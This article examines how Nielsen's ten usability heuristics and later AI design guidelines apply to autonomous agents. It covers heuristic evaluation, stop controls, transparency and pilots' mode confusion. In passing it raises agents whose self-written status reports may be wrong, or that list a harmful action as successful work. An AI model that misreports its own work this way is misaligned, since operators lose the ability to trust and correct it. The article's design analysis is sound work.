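# Usability heuristics applied to AI and autonomous systems

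## The ten heuristics and what autonomous systems change

A usability heuristic is a broad rule of thumb for judging whether an interface is easy and safe to use. The best-known set is a list of ten by the Danish usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, who put it in its current form in 1994. Designers keep the list in mind while designing an interface. Evaluators use it for heuristic evaluation, in which a few people check an interface against the rules without test users.

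Nielsen wrote the ten heuristics for software that waits for user input. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools or other software to carry out a task in several steps with limited supervision, and it mostly acts without waiting for input. Its operator is the person who supervises it and may have to intervene. Whether heuristics written for users of a word processor also help operators of an agent depends on where the heuristics came from and what counts as evidence that they work.

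### Where the list came from

Nielsen (2024), in *How I Developed the 10 Usability Heuristics*, recalled that he and Rolf Molich devised the list to classify faults in student exercises while teaching a user interface course at the Technical University of Denmark in 1989. They did this by "sitting around a table and talking". In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) observed that the guideline collections of the time had about a thousand rules, which developers found intimidating. Their own paper had nine, including "provide feedback", "prevent errors" and "provide clearly marked exits", although Nielsen's later account gives ten.

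The 1994 revision was based on more evidence than the original heuristics. In *Enhancing the Explanatory Power of Usability Heuristics*, Nielsen (1994) started with 101 principles from seven existing sets, including the design rules for the Apple Macintosh, and 249 usability problems from 11 earlier projects. He rated how well each principle explained each problem on a scale from 0 to 5, giving 25,149 ratings. He then ran a factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups variables that rise and fall together. Principles such as "make actions reversible" and "clearly marked exits" tended to score high on the same problems, so they fell into one group, which Nielsen named "user control and freedom".

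The seven strongest factors accounted for only 30% of the variation in the ratings, and it would have taken 53 factors to reach 90%. Nielsen kept the seven and added two more rules, on error messages and simple design, because they covered many of the problems that the seven left out, bringing the total to nine. The tenth, help and documentation, is not in the paper. It is in the revised set, which *Ten Usability Heuristics* credits to another of Nielsen's publications from the same year.

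| Heuristic | In plain words | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of system status | The system keeps users informed of what is going on through timely feedback | A progress bar shows how much of a file has uploaded |
| Match between system and the real world | The system uses words and ideas that users already know | A bank's menu offers "savings account" instead of a ten-digit number |
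| User control and freedom | Users can leave, cancel or undo an unwanted action | "Undo" brings back a deleted paragraph |
| Consistency and standards | The same word or control means the same thing everywhere | The same two keys copy text in every program |
| Error prevention | The design heads off mistakes before they happen | A booking form will not accept a date in the past |
| Recognition rather than recall | Users can see their options and need not remember them | A menu lists recently opened files |
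| Flexibility and efficiency of use | Shortcuts help experts and stay out of beginners' way | A frequent user sets up a one-key command |
| Aesthetic and minimalist design | The screen leaves out what users rarely need | A search page has one box and one button |
| Help users recognize, diagnose and recover from errors | Messages name the problem plainly and suggest a remedy | "This card has expired. Please try another" replaces an error code |
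| Help and documentation | Where users need instructions, they can find them and follow them | A question mark beside a tax field opens the steps for filling it in |

The plain wording of the heuristics stays close to *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics*, a summary from Nielsen's consultancy, Nielsen Norman Group. Nielsen acknowledges that the heuristics can conflict. For example, reporting every change of status makes a screen less minimalist.

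It is uncertain how well the ten heuristics apply beyond the kinds of interface they were based on. Those were text screens, graphical screens and telephone menus. Nielsen did all the rating himself, because only someone who had worked on the projects could judge the problems. In seven of the 11 projects, the problems had come from heuristic evaluations, which gives rules of this type an advantage in explaining them. Nielsen left open whether rules that explained old problems so well would also help evaluators find new ones. Thirty years later, he argued that the ten had lasted because they are based on basic mismatches between people and machines, whatever the technology, and that they would probably need no change for many more years. His argument has held up reasonably well for websites and phones. Agents are a harder test because they change what the machine does between one human action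 and the next.

### How a heuristic evaluation works

In Nielsen's *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation*, each evaluator first inspects the interface alone, usually for an hour or two. They go through it at least twice, first to get a feel for the flow and then to check individual elements against the list of heuristics. They record each fault separately and must name the heuristic it breaks rather than just say "I don't like this". The evaluators discuss their findings and merge their lists of faults only after everyone has finished.

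Evaluators next rate the severity of each problem. Princeton University's *Heuristic Evaluation Handout* lists three factors to consider: how often the problem occurs, how hard it is for users to overcome, and whether it keeps bothering them once they know about it. The usual scale runs from 0 (not a usability problem, in the evaluator's judgment) to 4 (a catastrophe). In a closing meeting, evaluators and designers can then use the list to develop ideas for a redesign, which the inspection does not otherwise supply.

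In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) gave evaluators the printed record of a call to a bank's automated telephone line. The caller wants to move $1,000 from savings to checking. The system prompts the caller for one account, then the other, then the amount in cents. It reads the transfer back and gives one key to confirm and another to cancel. The caller learns that they have no access to this function only after confirming. The record contained 16 known problems, and Nielsen ranked the late error message as the worst. On average, computer science students without usability training found 22% of the problems, usability specialists found 41%, and specialists who also knew telephone interfaces found 60%.

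Even a good evaluator misses many problems. In Nielsen and Molich's four experiments, the average evaluator found between 20% and 51% of the known problems. But evaluators miss different problems, and weak ones sometimes caught a problem that strong ones had overlooked, so pooling their lists helps more than picking the best evaluator. For the same reason, evaluators should work separately. Nielsen and Molich expected people who inspect together to steer each other towards the same problems, though they did not test this.

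Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, turned the gain from pooling into a formula. Let λ be the probability that one evaluator finds an average problem. The probability of missing it is then 1 − λ. If i evaluators work independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − λ)^i, and so

share of problems found by i evaluators = 1 − (1 − λ)^i

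λ averaged 0.31 across their 11 studies. At that rate, three evaluators would find about 67% of the problems (1 − 0.69³), five would find about 84% (1 − 0.69⁵), and ten would find about 98%. The standard advice is to use three to five people, mainly because the curve flattens quickly.

The 84% is the value for an average study, though people often repeat it as a constant. The average combines six heuristic evaluations with five tests on real users; for the heuristic evaluations alone, Nielsen gives a mean λ of 0.34. In individual studies, λ ranged from 0.12, in a user test of an office suite, to 0.58, for the telephone specialists and the bank line. Five evaluators would find 47% of the problems at a λ of 0.12 and 99% at 0.58.

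The formula also assumes that evaluators do not influence each other, that finding one problem does not make another easier to find, and that everyone examines the same fixed set of problems. It uses a single average λ for problems that differ widely in how visible they are, which makes it overestimate the share found. Suppose that half the problems in an interface are obvious (λ = 0.60) and half are nearly invisible (λ = 0.02). The average is still 0.31, but five evaluators would find 99% of the obvious problems and 10% of the others, or about 54% overall. Analysts also have to estimate the total number of problems from those found, so a problem that every evaluator misses may never be counted.

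Heuristic evaluation is weak at finding missing or unclear exits, which matters especially for systems that act by themselves. When Nielsen broke down 211 problems from six inspections by heuristic, these were the hardest to find. Three evaluators together found 40% of them, compared with more than half for every other heuristic. Only nine of the 211 problems were of this kind, so the figure is uncertain. In a related result, evaluators who worked from paper mockups often overlooked missing elements, a category that would include a missing stop button. This is probably because, as Nielsen suggests, someone using a running system gets stuck where a control is missing, while someone reading a mockup turns the page.

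### What the rules assume about software

The bank's telephone line is typical of the software the heuristics were written for. It did nothing until the caller pressed a key, the same keys led to the same place on every call, and it spoke one sentence at a time, so the caller could follow everything that happened. An AI agent can depart from all three behaviors, though not to the same degree.

Nielsen's heuristics assume that a system acts when told and that mistakes are the user's. "User control and freedom" provides an emergency exit for people who choose a function by accident, and "error prevention" includes asking them to confirm before they commit to an action. An agent, however, turns one instruction into many actions. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that read a screen and click on it as a person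 would, and allows them up to 30 steps per task. Someone who asks such an agent to cancel old subscriptions leaves it to decide which ones are old. If it cancels the wrong one, the user never chose that action and may not know about it, in which case an undo button is little use.

One remedy is an approval prompt, a request for the user's permission before the system takes an action. At least for that step, the agent goes back to acting only when told. But each prompt interrupts the user, and it protects nobody if the user clicks "yes" without reading.

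The agent also comes between the person and the older software, so a warning written for people reaches the agent first and may never reach the person. Liu and colleagues point out that these agents see an interface as a series of separate screenshots, so they can miss a message that appears briefly or only when the pointer hovers over something. The researchers include "visibility of system status" and "user control and freedom" among the five heuristics that need adapting when the user is an agent.

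**The same input can lead to different actions.** Language models commonly pick each piece of their output at random from a set of weighted options, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Liu and colleagues set it to 1.0 for their base models and averaged success over several runs. A button may keep its label and place, as "consistency and standards" requires, while the actions that follow from pressing it vary. After watching ten good runs, users can predict the eleventh less reliably than they think. This invites over-reliance, which means accepting what a system says or does when it is wrong.

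Variation also makes the inspection method less reliable. Five people who read the same printed transcript of a phone call face the same 16 problems, but five people who each try an agent for an hour may see five different sequences of events. An evaluator who does not report a fault may never have encountered it. λ then depends on both how well evaluators spot faults and how often the faults occur, and adding evaluators does not remove the need for more runs.

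**It works slowly enough to be watched.** Autonomous systems break this assumption only partly. Liu and colleagues note that agents that click through screens are still less efficient than human experts, and a patient person could follow one. But an agent that sends commands directly to other software can delete a folder or email a whole customer list in a single step. Several agents can also run at once. Even a slow agent may work for longer than anyone wants to watch, since people hand over tasks in order to do something else.

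Timely feedback helps only if the operator can use it to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next, which is called situation awareness. The corresponding property of the interface is automation transparency, the extent to which it shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. When transparency is poor, the operator can experience mode confusion, believing that the system is in one operating state when it is in another. For example, an office worker might think that an agent is drafting replies when it is already sending them.

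Nielsen Norman Group's *Visibility of System Status*, a poster on the first heuristic, advises designers that the system should take no action with consequences without informing users. Users of conventional software usually know about an action already, because they have just ordered it. When an agent takes 30 steps to complete a task, someone has to decide which steps have consequences and how to report those so that users notice them among the rest.

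Autonomous systems can also be harder to stop. The bank's caller could hang up at any point before confirming. That is close to an external stop, which halts a system without relying on it to read and obey a message. Typing "stop" into a chat window is not an external stop if the agent has to read the word and act on it, and closing the window may not halt an agent that runs on a remote server.

Older automation broke some of these assumptions long before language models. An autopilot corrects a plane's course without a new command each time. A nightly backup copies files faster than anyone could read their names, but it does the same job every night. Agents can break all the assumptions at once, and they do so in ordinary offices, where the operator usually has no training in supervising automated systems.

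### Four levels of evidence

Saying that a heuristic "works" can mean that experts can use it to find problems, that users say they prefer the result, that people perform a task better, or that there is less harm in real use. These are different outcome levels, meaning what a study measures. For example, inspectors can agree that an agent's new stop button is easy to see, users can report that they feel in control, and laboratory participants can halt the agent within two seconds, while in real offices the agent does the damage before anyone notices.

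Heuristic evaluation has a record of finding problems, but much more is needed to establish anything beyond that. Nielsen and Molich did not check their problems in user tests. They argued that most were obvious faults by the field's standards, which is reasonable for a phone menu but less so for a new type of system for which the field has few settled standards. The severity ratings in Nielsen's 1992 study were also judgments made without measuring users. Nielsen calculates that four evaluators costing $6,400 would find problems worth $395,000, but this assumes $15,000 per problem, and he adds that only the problems a company fixes before release bring real value. *Problem Prioritization in Usability Evaluation*, which combined a field study with an experiment, found that fixing problems cost more than finding them. Nielsen and Landauer also warn that fixes often introduce new problems because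 they change the design.

Users' opinions of a product may not match how well they perform with it. In the 1994 analysis, the rule about simple and attractive design mostly explained minor problems, but Nielsen kept it because looks matter for satisfaction and sales. A product can thus please people more without removing anything that stops them from finishing their work. An inconsistent layout may also slow users down by less than a second each time, too little for them to complain about, and still add up to a large loss for telephone operators who use the screen all day. Agents add the risk that a reassuring display raises both users' trust and their acceptance of wrong results.

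Finally, good performance in an experiment is weak evidence about rare accidents. The formula for evaluators applies here, with the chance of an accident in place of λ. If an agent's stop control fails harmfully once in 10,000 uses, the probability of at least one such failure in an experiment with 100 uses is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. Participants also watch the screen because the experimenter has asked them to, but an operator with other work to do will not keep that up for long. Records of real use can include rare failures, but they seldom have a comparison group, so it is hard to tell from them whether a different display or a better stop button would have prevented a failure.

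## How the heuristics were rewritten for AI

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out an early group of usability rules for software that acts on its own guesses. It appeared in 1999, five years after Nielsen settled his ten heuristics. At the time, some interface researchers wanted software agents that watch what people do and act for them, while others wanted better tools for people to do things directly. Horvitz argued for combining the two and gave 12 principles for systems in which either the person or the software can take the next step.

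Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email as the user opened it and guessed whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Most of the 12 principles deal with the chance that such a guess is wrong, whereas Nielsen's rules guard mainly against the user's mistakes. The software should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, for which Horvitz gives a formula, and ask the user when an answer would settle an important doubt. It should also do less when it is unsure. For example, if LookOut could not find a definite time in a message, it showed the likely week and left the rest to the user.

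### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

Twenty years later, Horvitz and 12 co-authors published *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019), which became a standard list for AI products. They collected 168 candidate rules from company products and guidelines, press articles and research papers. Three team members sorted the rules into 35 concepts. The team then reduced these to 20 draft guidelines by removing concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), tied to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or not specific to AI.

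A heuristic evaluation usually tests a product, but eleven team members used one to test the draft rules. They looked for places where 13 AI products or features, including email filters, a route planner and photo organizers, followed or broke each rule. The team merged rules that overlapped and dropped some that it could rarely find in use. It also required each guideline to start with a verb, have about ten words at most and contain no conjunction, so that an inspector could tell whether a product followed it. "Allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal" therefore became three guidelines.

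This produced 18 guidelines. After 49 practitioners tried them on 20 products, the team reworded nine. A panel of 11 experts preferred the new wording for all but one of those nine. By the team's count, eight of the 18 correspond to Horvitz's principles. Microsoft's web page for designers, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, still presents the list as best practice.

### Lists for generative AI and for agents

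The products in Microsoft's study mostly ranked, filtered or suggested things. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, by Weisz, He and colleagues at IBM (2024), argued that the older rules fit poorly when AI produces text, images or code. Nielsen's consistency heuristic, for example, fits poorly because each click on "generate" can give a different result for the same input. The team also thought that Microsoft's guideline on explaining why a system did something matters less when the user only wants a good picture.

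Weisz and colleagues developed their list over four rounds. A literature review gave seven principles, which they published in *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2023). Comments from a research workshop and from IBM designers raised the number to eight. Next, 18 practitioners inspected nine products, including ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, and found 286 examples of the principles in use. Finally, two IBM product teams used the list to brainstorm 102 design ideas.

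The final list has six principles, each with four strategies for carrying it out. Three reinterpret concerns that designers already had about AI: design responsibly, design for users' mental models, and design for appropriate trust and reliance. The other three respond to what generative AI does differently:

- Design for generative variability: help users handle several different outputs from one request.
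- Design for co-creation: let users steer the process and edit the results.
- Design for imperfection: warn users about flaws and give them ways to fix them.

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) covers agents that carry out long tasks, which neither company's team was writing for. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University based its principles on a review of the research since Microsoft's list. In April 2026 they searched a large computing library for papers with "human-agent", or both "agent" and "design", in the title. The search returned 216 records, of which they kept 106 papers after screening. They identified 15 themes in these papers and turned each into a candidate principle. They then tried the candidates on current agents and dropped one that concerned the design process instead of the agent's behavior, leaving 14.

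This method makes the list easy to trace to its evidence, but the evidence has gaps. Researchers who study aircraft and cars usually use the word "automation", so a search for "agent" in titles would miss much of their work. Apart from general work on people and agents, the largest group of papers was about negotiation. Some principles also rest on little evidence. "Support shared repair" comes mainly from one study, which found that users preferred to share with a conversational agent the work of clearing up misunderstandings.

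Zhu and colleagues kept the four stages that Microsoft's team used to organize its guidelines, so readers can compare the two lists side by side.

| Stage | Amershi and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Make clear what the system can do<br>2. Make clear how well it can do it | 1. Set accurate expectations<br>2. Calibrate anthropomorphism (human likeness) to task and context<br>3. Establish clear relational framing (such as assistant or companion) |
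| During interaction | 3. Time services based on context<br>4. Show contextually relevant information<br>5. Match relevant social norms<br>6. Mitigate social biases | 4. Negotiate shared control<br>5. Make intent transparent<br>6. Use appropriate social cues<br>7. Manage proactive initiative |
| When wrong | 7. Support efficient invocation<br>8. Support efficient dismissal<br>9. Support efficient correction<br>10. Scope services when in doubt<br>11. Make clear why the system did what it did | 12. Support shared repair<br>13. Tailor recovery to failure type<br>14. Combine cognitive and affective repair (explain and apologize) |
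| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions<br>13. Learn from user behavior<br>14. Update and adapt cautiously<br>15. Encourage granular feedback<br>16. Convey the consequences of user actions<br>17. Provide global controls<br>18. Notify users about changes | 8. Adapt to user state dynamically<br>9. Capture user goals and values in memory<br>10. Actively prevent unhealthy dependency<br>11. Maintain behavioral consistency |

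### What carried over and what is new

The next table pairs each of Nielsen's ten heuristics with its nearest counterpart in the later lists, based on what a designer must do to follow each rule. The pairings are judgments, and some are loose. Rows marked "New" cover matters that Nielsen's heuristics do not address. Numbers show each rule's position in its own list.

| Nielsen's heuristic | Horvitz | Amershi and colleagues | Weisz and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
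|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of system status | None | In part: reasons (11), consequences (16), changes (18) | In part: show the outputs so far | Transparent intent (5) |
| Match with the real world | Socially appropriate behavior (10) | Social norms (5) | Understand the user's mental model | Social cues (6) |
| User control and freedom | Invocation and termination (6) | Dismissal (8), correction (9), global controls (17) | Input settings, co-editing | Shared control (4) |
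| Consistency and standards | None | Cautious updates (14) | Reversed: prepare users for variation | Behavioral consistency (11) |
| Error prevention | Ask (5) or do less (8) when unsure | Scope services when in doubt (10) | Friction at key decisions | In part: avoid costly errors (13) |
| Recognition rather than recall | Memory of recent interactions (11) | Remember recent interactions (12) | Show the outputs so far | Goals and values in memory (9) |
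| Flexibility and efficiency | Direct invocation (6) | Efficient invocation (7), global controls (17) | Controls suited to the use case | Adapt to user state (8) |
| Minimalist design | None | Loosely: relevant information (4) | None | Loosely: fit explanations to the task (5) |
| Recovery from errors | Refine results together (9) | Correction (9), reasons (11) | Ways to improve outputs | Shared repair (12), explain and apologize (14) |
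| Help and documentation | None | Loosely: what the system can do (1) | Teach effective use | Loosely: accurate expectations (1) |
| **New:** how often the system errs | None | How well it works (2) | Make uncertainty visible | In part: accurate expectations (1) |
| **New:** learning over time | Learn by observing (12) | Learn from user behavior (13) | Teach the system about the user | Adapt to user state (8) |
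| **New:** timing of unrequested actions | Attention and timing (3) | Time services (3) | None | Proactive initiative (7) |
| **New:** social bias | None | Mitigate biases (6) | Test and monitor for harms | In part: avoid stereotypes (6) |
| **New:** shared control | In part: refine results together (9) | None | In part: co-editing | Shared control (4) |
| **New:** dependency | None | None | None | Prevent unhealthy dependency (10) |

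Microsoft's second guideline, to tell users how often the system makes mistakes, is perhaps the clearest break with the ten heuristics. A designer of conventional software would treat known errors as bugs to fix before release, but the guideline is meant for systems that will still make errors after release. One of the practitioners' examples was a music service that introduced its picks with "we think you'll like".

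Learning over time conflicts with consistency, because a system that adapts to its user changes its behavior. Microsoft's list includes both learning and cautious change, and designers have to decide how to balance them. Zhu and colleagues prioritize consistency over accuracy. They cite experiments in which people could compensate for an agent's errors when the errors followed a pattern but not when they were random.

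A person can become dependent even on a system that is usually right, by losing the skill or confidence to manage without it. This differs from over-reliance, which Weisz and colleagues already address by advising designers to slow users down at key decisions. Zhu and colleagues want designers to remove nonessential features that encourage dependency, such as flattery and exaggerated claims about what the agent can do.

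UX Tigers, where Nielsen publishes his articles, summarizes a study that compared Microsoft's guidelines with four older sets by topic. Principles about cognition, such as memory and attention, made up 38% to 57% of the older sets but 23% of Microsoft's. Principles about communication made up 38% of Microsoft's set, compared with 32% of Nielsen's ten. Principles about control shifted from operating a tool to supervising a system that acts for the user. These percentages are rough, since the human and AI raters agreed on a principle's main topic only 60% of the time.

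### What the rewriting lost

The biggest gap in Microsoft's list, in the first row of the mapping table, is that no guideline covers showing what the system is doing now. Guideline 11 covers the reasons for something it has already done, guideline 16 the future effects of the user's choices, and guideline 18 new features. The gap matters a great deal for an agent halfway through a batch of payments, but hardly at all for a list of recommended songs, which appears all at once.

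Two of the 20 draft guidelines, "informing the user when to take control" and "fallback to a human where appropriate", dealt with handing control back to a person. Amershi and colleagues found few applications of either in their 13 products. They judged both to be instances of guideline 10, "scope services when in doubt", and removed them as separate rules. But guideline 10 applies when the system is uncertain about the user's goals, and a system may need help even when the goal is clear. A self-driving car can have the correct destination and still be unable to detect the lane. An inspector using guideline 10 might check that the car confirms the address but overlook how it warns the driver to take over.

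The choice of products strongly affected the result. Someone reading a news feed or a page of search results is already in control, so the system has no control to hand back. An evaluator who spends an hour with a photo organizer will seldom have a use for a rule about emergencies, however important that rule is elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that semi-autonomous vehicles, robot-assisted surgery and financial systems may need specialized guidelines. They also chose rules that an inspector could check by looking at an interface, so they left out advice to be "especially conservative in the beginning", which depends on how developers build the underlying model.

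None of the 18 guidelines explicitly covers halting an action already under way. Guideline 8 comes closest. Under it, designers should make it easy to "dismiss or ignore undesired AI system services", and the practitioners' examples include scrolling past recommendations, hiding an advertisement and saying "nevermind" to a voice assistant. In all of these, the user turns down an offer. Unlike a recommendation, an agent can still do harm when the user ignores it, because it keeps acting. In one other example, a fitness tracker did not make clear how to turn off background step counting, which is a running process. A generous reader could therefore stretch guideline 8 to cover a stop button, but a design team could satisfy it without building one.

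Guideline 9 applies after the system has got something wrong, and helps users edit the result or recover from it. Guideline 17 lets users set in advance what the system monitors and how it behaves. One practitioner reported a violation of guideline 17 because an email filter could only be switched on or off. That complaint is fair for an email filter, but for an agent with access to a bank account, the first thing to check is whether users can switch it off.

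Horvitz's sixth principle used the stronger word "terminate", although his example was mild. A LookOut user who did not want help could say "go away", and the animated assistant would nod and disappear.

The IBM list went through a similar change. Its early version included human control, but some of the 18 practitioners thought "controls" included any on-screen tool, such as Photoshop's editing tools. Weisz and colleagues therefore renamed the principle "co-creation". The new name is clearer for image generators, where a user can easily throw away a bad picture. But none of the 24 final strategies deals with stopping the system.

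Zhu and colleagues restore some of what was missing by requiring, in their fourth principle, "explicit mechanisms for users to override or adjust agent initiative at any point". The principle is titled "Negotiate shared control", but negotiation suits dividing up a long task better than handling an emergency. It sets no time limit for an override to take effect, and it does not require an external stop, so typing "stop" into a chat window might satisfy it.

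### Whether AI needs a new list

Nielsen himself supplied a main argument for writing new heuristics. In *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, Nielsen (2023) divided the history of computing into three periods. Under batch processing, people submitted a complete job and collected the result later, often the next morning. From about 1964, they gave commands one at a time and could adjust after each. With AI, they describe the outcome they want and the system works out the steps, which he said "completely reverses the locus of control". Weisz and colleagues cite this claim as a reason for new principles. If users no longer control how the work is done, rules that assume they do may mislead designers.

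In a later article, *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen wrote that his ten heuristics "will still hold, but must be reinterpreted". Visibility of system status now means showing users how the system has interpreted their intent, what it is doing and what it plans to do next. User control and freedom now means that people can interrupt a plan, correct a misunderstanding and safely reverse changes across several systems. He added that this heuristic has become both more important and harder to follow, because an agent may already have sent an email or booked a ticket.

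Others defend the ten heuristics on similar grounds. *Do Nielsen's heuristics still matter for AI experiences?*, a discussion on a design firm's forum, presents the view that they still work because they describe how people think and make mistakes, regardless of the interface. Cohoon (2026), writing for Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory, gives the example of coding agents that show a "diff", a display of the changes to a file. This follows designers' long-standing advice to help users foresee the consequences of their actions.

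Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the same rule. Nielsen keeps the titles of his heuristics but replaces most of the instructions under them. An evaluator with only the 1994 wording would probably look for an undo button and might not ask whether an agent can reverse changes in three different programs. For that evaluator, the reinterpretation is effectively a new list. A fair test would have two similar groups of evaluators review the same agent, one using the original ten heuristics and the other a newer list, and compare the serious problems they found. Amershi, Weisz, Zhu and their colleagues instead checked whether people could understand their rules and apply them to products.

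The claim that AI is a new paradigm is also weaker for agents than for chatbots. In *Slow AI*, Nielsen (2025) observed that agents running for hours or days bring back batch processing, the oldest of his three periods. LookOut was already inferring users' goals from their email in 1999.

Zhu and colleagues address the doubt that evidence from simpler agents may not apply to today's. They reply that their principles reflect the relationship between people and agents, which outlasts any particular technology. Nielsen defends his ten heuristics in a similar way. But if good rules survive a change of technology, his list may also need only additions.

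A more general objection is that all such principles are too vague to improve a technical system, because engineers are used to scored benchmarks and cannot measure "negotiate shared control". Zhu and colleagues agree that principles are not enough by themselves, but answer that principles help teams inspect a product, as they did with nine agents, and decide what to measure. For shared control, a test could check whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect the agent. For dependency, a test could count flattery, exaggerated claims and cases of inappropriate reliance.

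That answer is convincing but incomplete, because it leaves the hardest choices open. Two teams could test whether users can interrupt an agent, one allowing it half a second to stop and the other a minute, and both could report following the principle. The newer principles are also harder to check than Microsoft's because several of them combine requirements. An agent that explains its mistake but does not apologize has followed only half of "combine cognitive and affective repair". Microsoft banned conjunctions from its guidelines to prevent that sort of ambiguity.

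### Systems that act without being asked

A proactive system starts something that the user did not request, such as sending a reminder or drafting a reply. Nielsen's ten heuristics offer little guidance on such systems. Under Microsoft's guideline 3, designers should time services to suit the user's task and surroundings. Several practitioners found this guideline irrelevant because their products acted only on request.

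Zhu and colleagues are stricter, saying that an agent should respond to requests by default and interrupt only when the matter is urgent enough. They cite research in which people tolerated non-urgent interruptions poorly. In another study, a music assistant that offered a lot of unrequested guidance made people more aware of their own feelings and thoughts. This was part of what its designers intended, but users found the assistant less useful, so their opinions alone would count against it.

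In *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen expects software to take more initiative. He describes systems that infer what a user probably wants from calendar entries, screen content and even cursor hesitations, then offer it for confirmation. To limit the risk, he recommends "progressive delegation", in which an agent starts by drafting and asking, and the user lets it take low-risk actions and later more serious ones as it builds a track record. For long tasks, he proposes a "run contract", in which the agent states its expected time, its maximum cost and what it will not do, such as emailing people outside the company. This contract replaces many small interruptions with one decision at the start, when the user knows least about what will go wrong.

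*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) suggests how hard it is for an agent to communicate the right amount with its user. Researchers asked people to think aloud while using commercial agents, then interviewed them. The tasks were simple and the agents generally completed them, but participants struggled. The agents acted as if users already trusted them, without having given users reason to. They also did not adapt to different ways of working together, and they produced an overwhelming amount of communication. More messages might satisfy a literal reading of "visibility of system status" while making it harder for the user to follow what is happening.

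Nielsen proposes that an agent send an immediate alert only when it cannot continue without the user, an email when a decision affects quality, and a periodic digest for finished work. But if the agent sorts the messages itself and has misunderstood its task, it may report a harmful action in the digest as successfully completed work.

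## Showing what an autonomous system is doing

Airline pilots had trouble keeping track of automation long before people delegated office work to AI agents. By the early 1990s, many airliners had a flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, investigated why pilots experience mode confusion with this system. Most of their explanation also applies to agents. Language models add another difficulty, because the model may write its own status reports, and these can be wrong.

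### How operators lose track

A mode is an operating state that determines how a system behaves and what a given input does. Early research on mode errors covered simple devices such as word processors, where an error occurs only when the user does something, like typing a command that suits one mode while the device is in another.

Sarter and Woods argued that cockpit automation no longer fit this picture, because a flight management system can change mode without any input from the pilot. It may do so when the plane reaches a programmed altitude, or to keep the plane out of an unsafe configuration. A pilot who doesn't notice the change may fail to correct it. A pilot's deliberate input can also have a hidden effect. On one aircraft, choosing a lower altitude while within 200 feet of the previous target also switched on a descent mode that ignores altitude limits, which contributed to a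 crash at Bangalore.

Some cockpit displays made it harder for pilots to tell what the automation was doing. On one aircraft, pilots entered either a rate of descent or an angle of descent in the same small window, where 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. They had to check a separate indicator to know which one the number was.

Sarter and Woods tested how well 20 pilots followed the automation during a simulated mission that included difficult events. During an aborted takeoff, 65% did not realize that the automation was controlling engine thrust. Only four of the 20 managed the automation completely correctly, and one of those four was following standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. Some pilots who had missed the active mode could describe it accurately afterwards, so they had the knowledge but did not use it in time. The figures help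 identify situations in which pilots lose track of the automation, but they don't measure how often this happens in normal flight, because the sample is small and the researchers chose events likely to cause trouble.

Sarter and Woods attributed mode errors to pilots' mistaken ideas of how the automation worked and to displays that made its state hard to read. Sarter named both causes again in *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, a later review of 20 years of research. Designers can do more about the displays than about pilots' mistaken ideas. Sarter and Woods wrote that pilots in automated cockpits most often ask what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next, and they added a fourth question: how did we get into that mode?

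### What "status" has to cover

The first three questions roughly match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating), set out in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, divides mode problems similarly. Operators may misidentify the current mode, misunderstand how it behaves, or fail to predict what it will do.

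Endsley's levels describe what an operator knows. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, turned them into a specification for what an interface should show. Working for the US Army Research Laboratory, they proposed three levels of information:

1. The agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
2. Its reasons for those actions, including the constraints it considered.
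3. The outcome it expects, the chance of success and any uncertainty about the forecast.

In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, so an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely result. They also do not expect transparency to always increase trust. A good display should make people trust an unreliable system less. If users in a survey trust a more transparent agent more, that is therefore weak evidence that the display is good, unless the agent deserved the extra trust.

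This model was designed mainly for military robots and vehicles. An agent in an office may hold passwords to several systems and work for an hour with nobody watching, which calls for a longer list. Combining the model with the pilots' fourth question and these features of agents gives seven status elements:

- **Current mode:** whether the agent is planning, rehearsing or making real changes.
- **Current action:** what it is doing now, and to which file, account or database.
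- **Next steps:** what it intends to do, especially anything that nobody can undo.
- **Authority held:** what it can do without asking. An agent that is only reading files may still have permission to delete them.
- **Confidence:** how likely the plan is to work, and where the agent is guessing.
- **Changes so far:** what is different now from when it started.
- **Progress:** whether it is working, waiting for something or stuck.

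The list omits the agent's reasons because they explain the entries, and an operator usually wants an explanation only when an entry looks odd. Reasons are also the hardest part of an agent's status to verify.

### A database migration on three displays

Suppose an online shop stores each customer's address as a single line of text and wants separate fields for street, city and postcode. A developer asks a coding agent to migrate the addresses to the new structure, first on a small test copy of the database and then, if that works, on the live database that the shop depends on. Both runs have the same six steps: make a backup, add the new columns, copy the addresses in batches, check the result, switch the shop's software to the new columns, and delete the old column.

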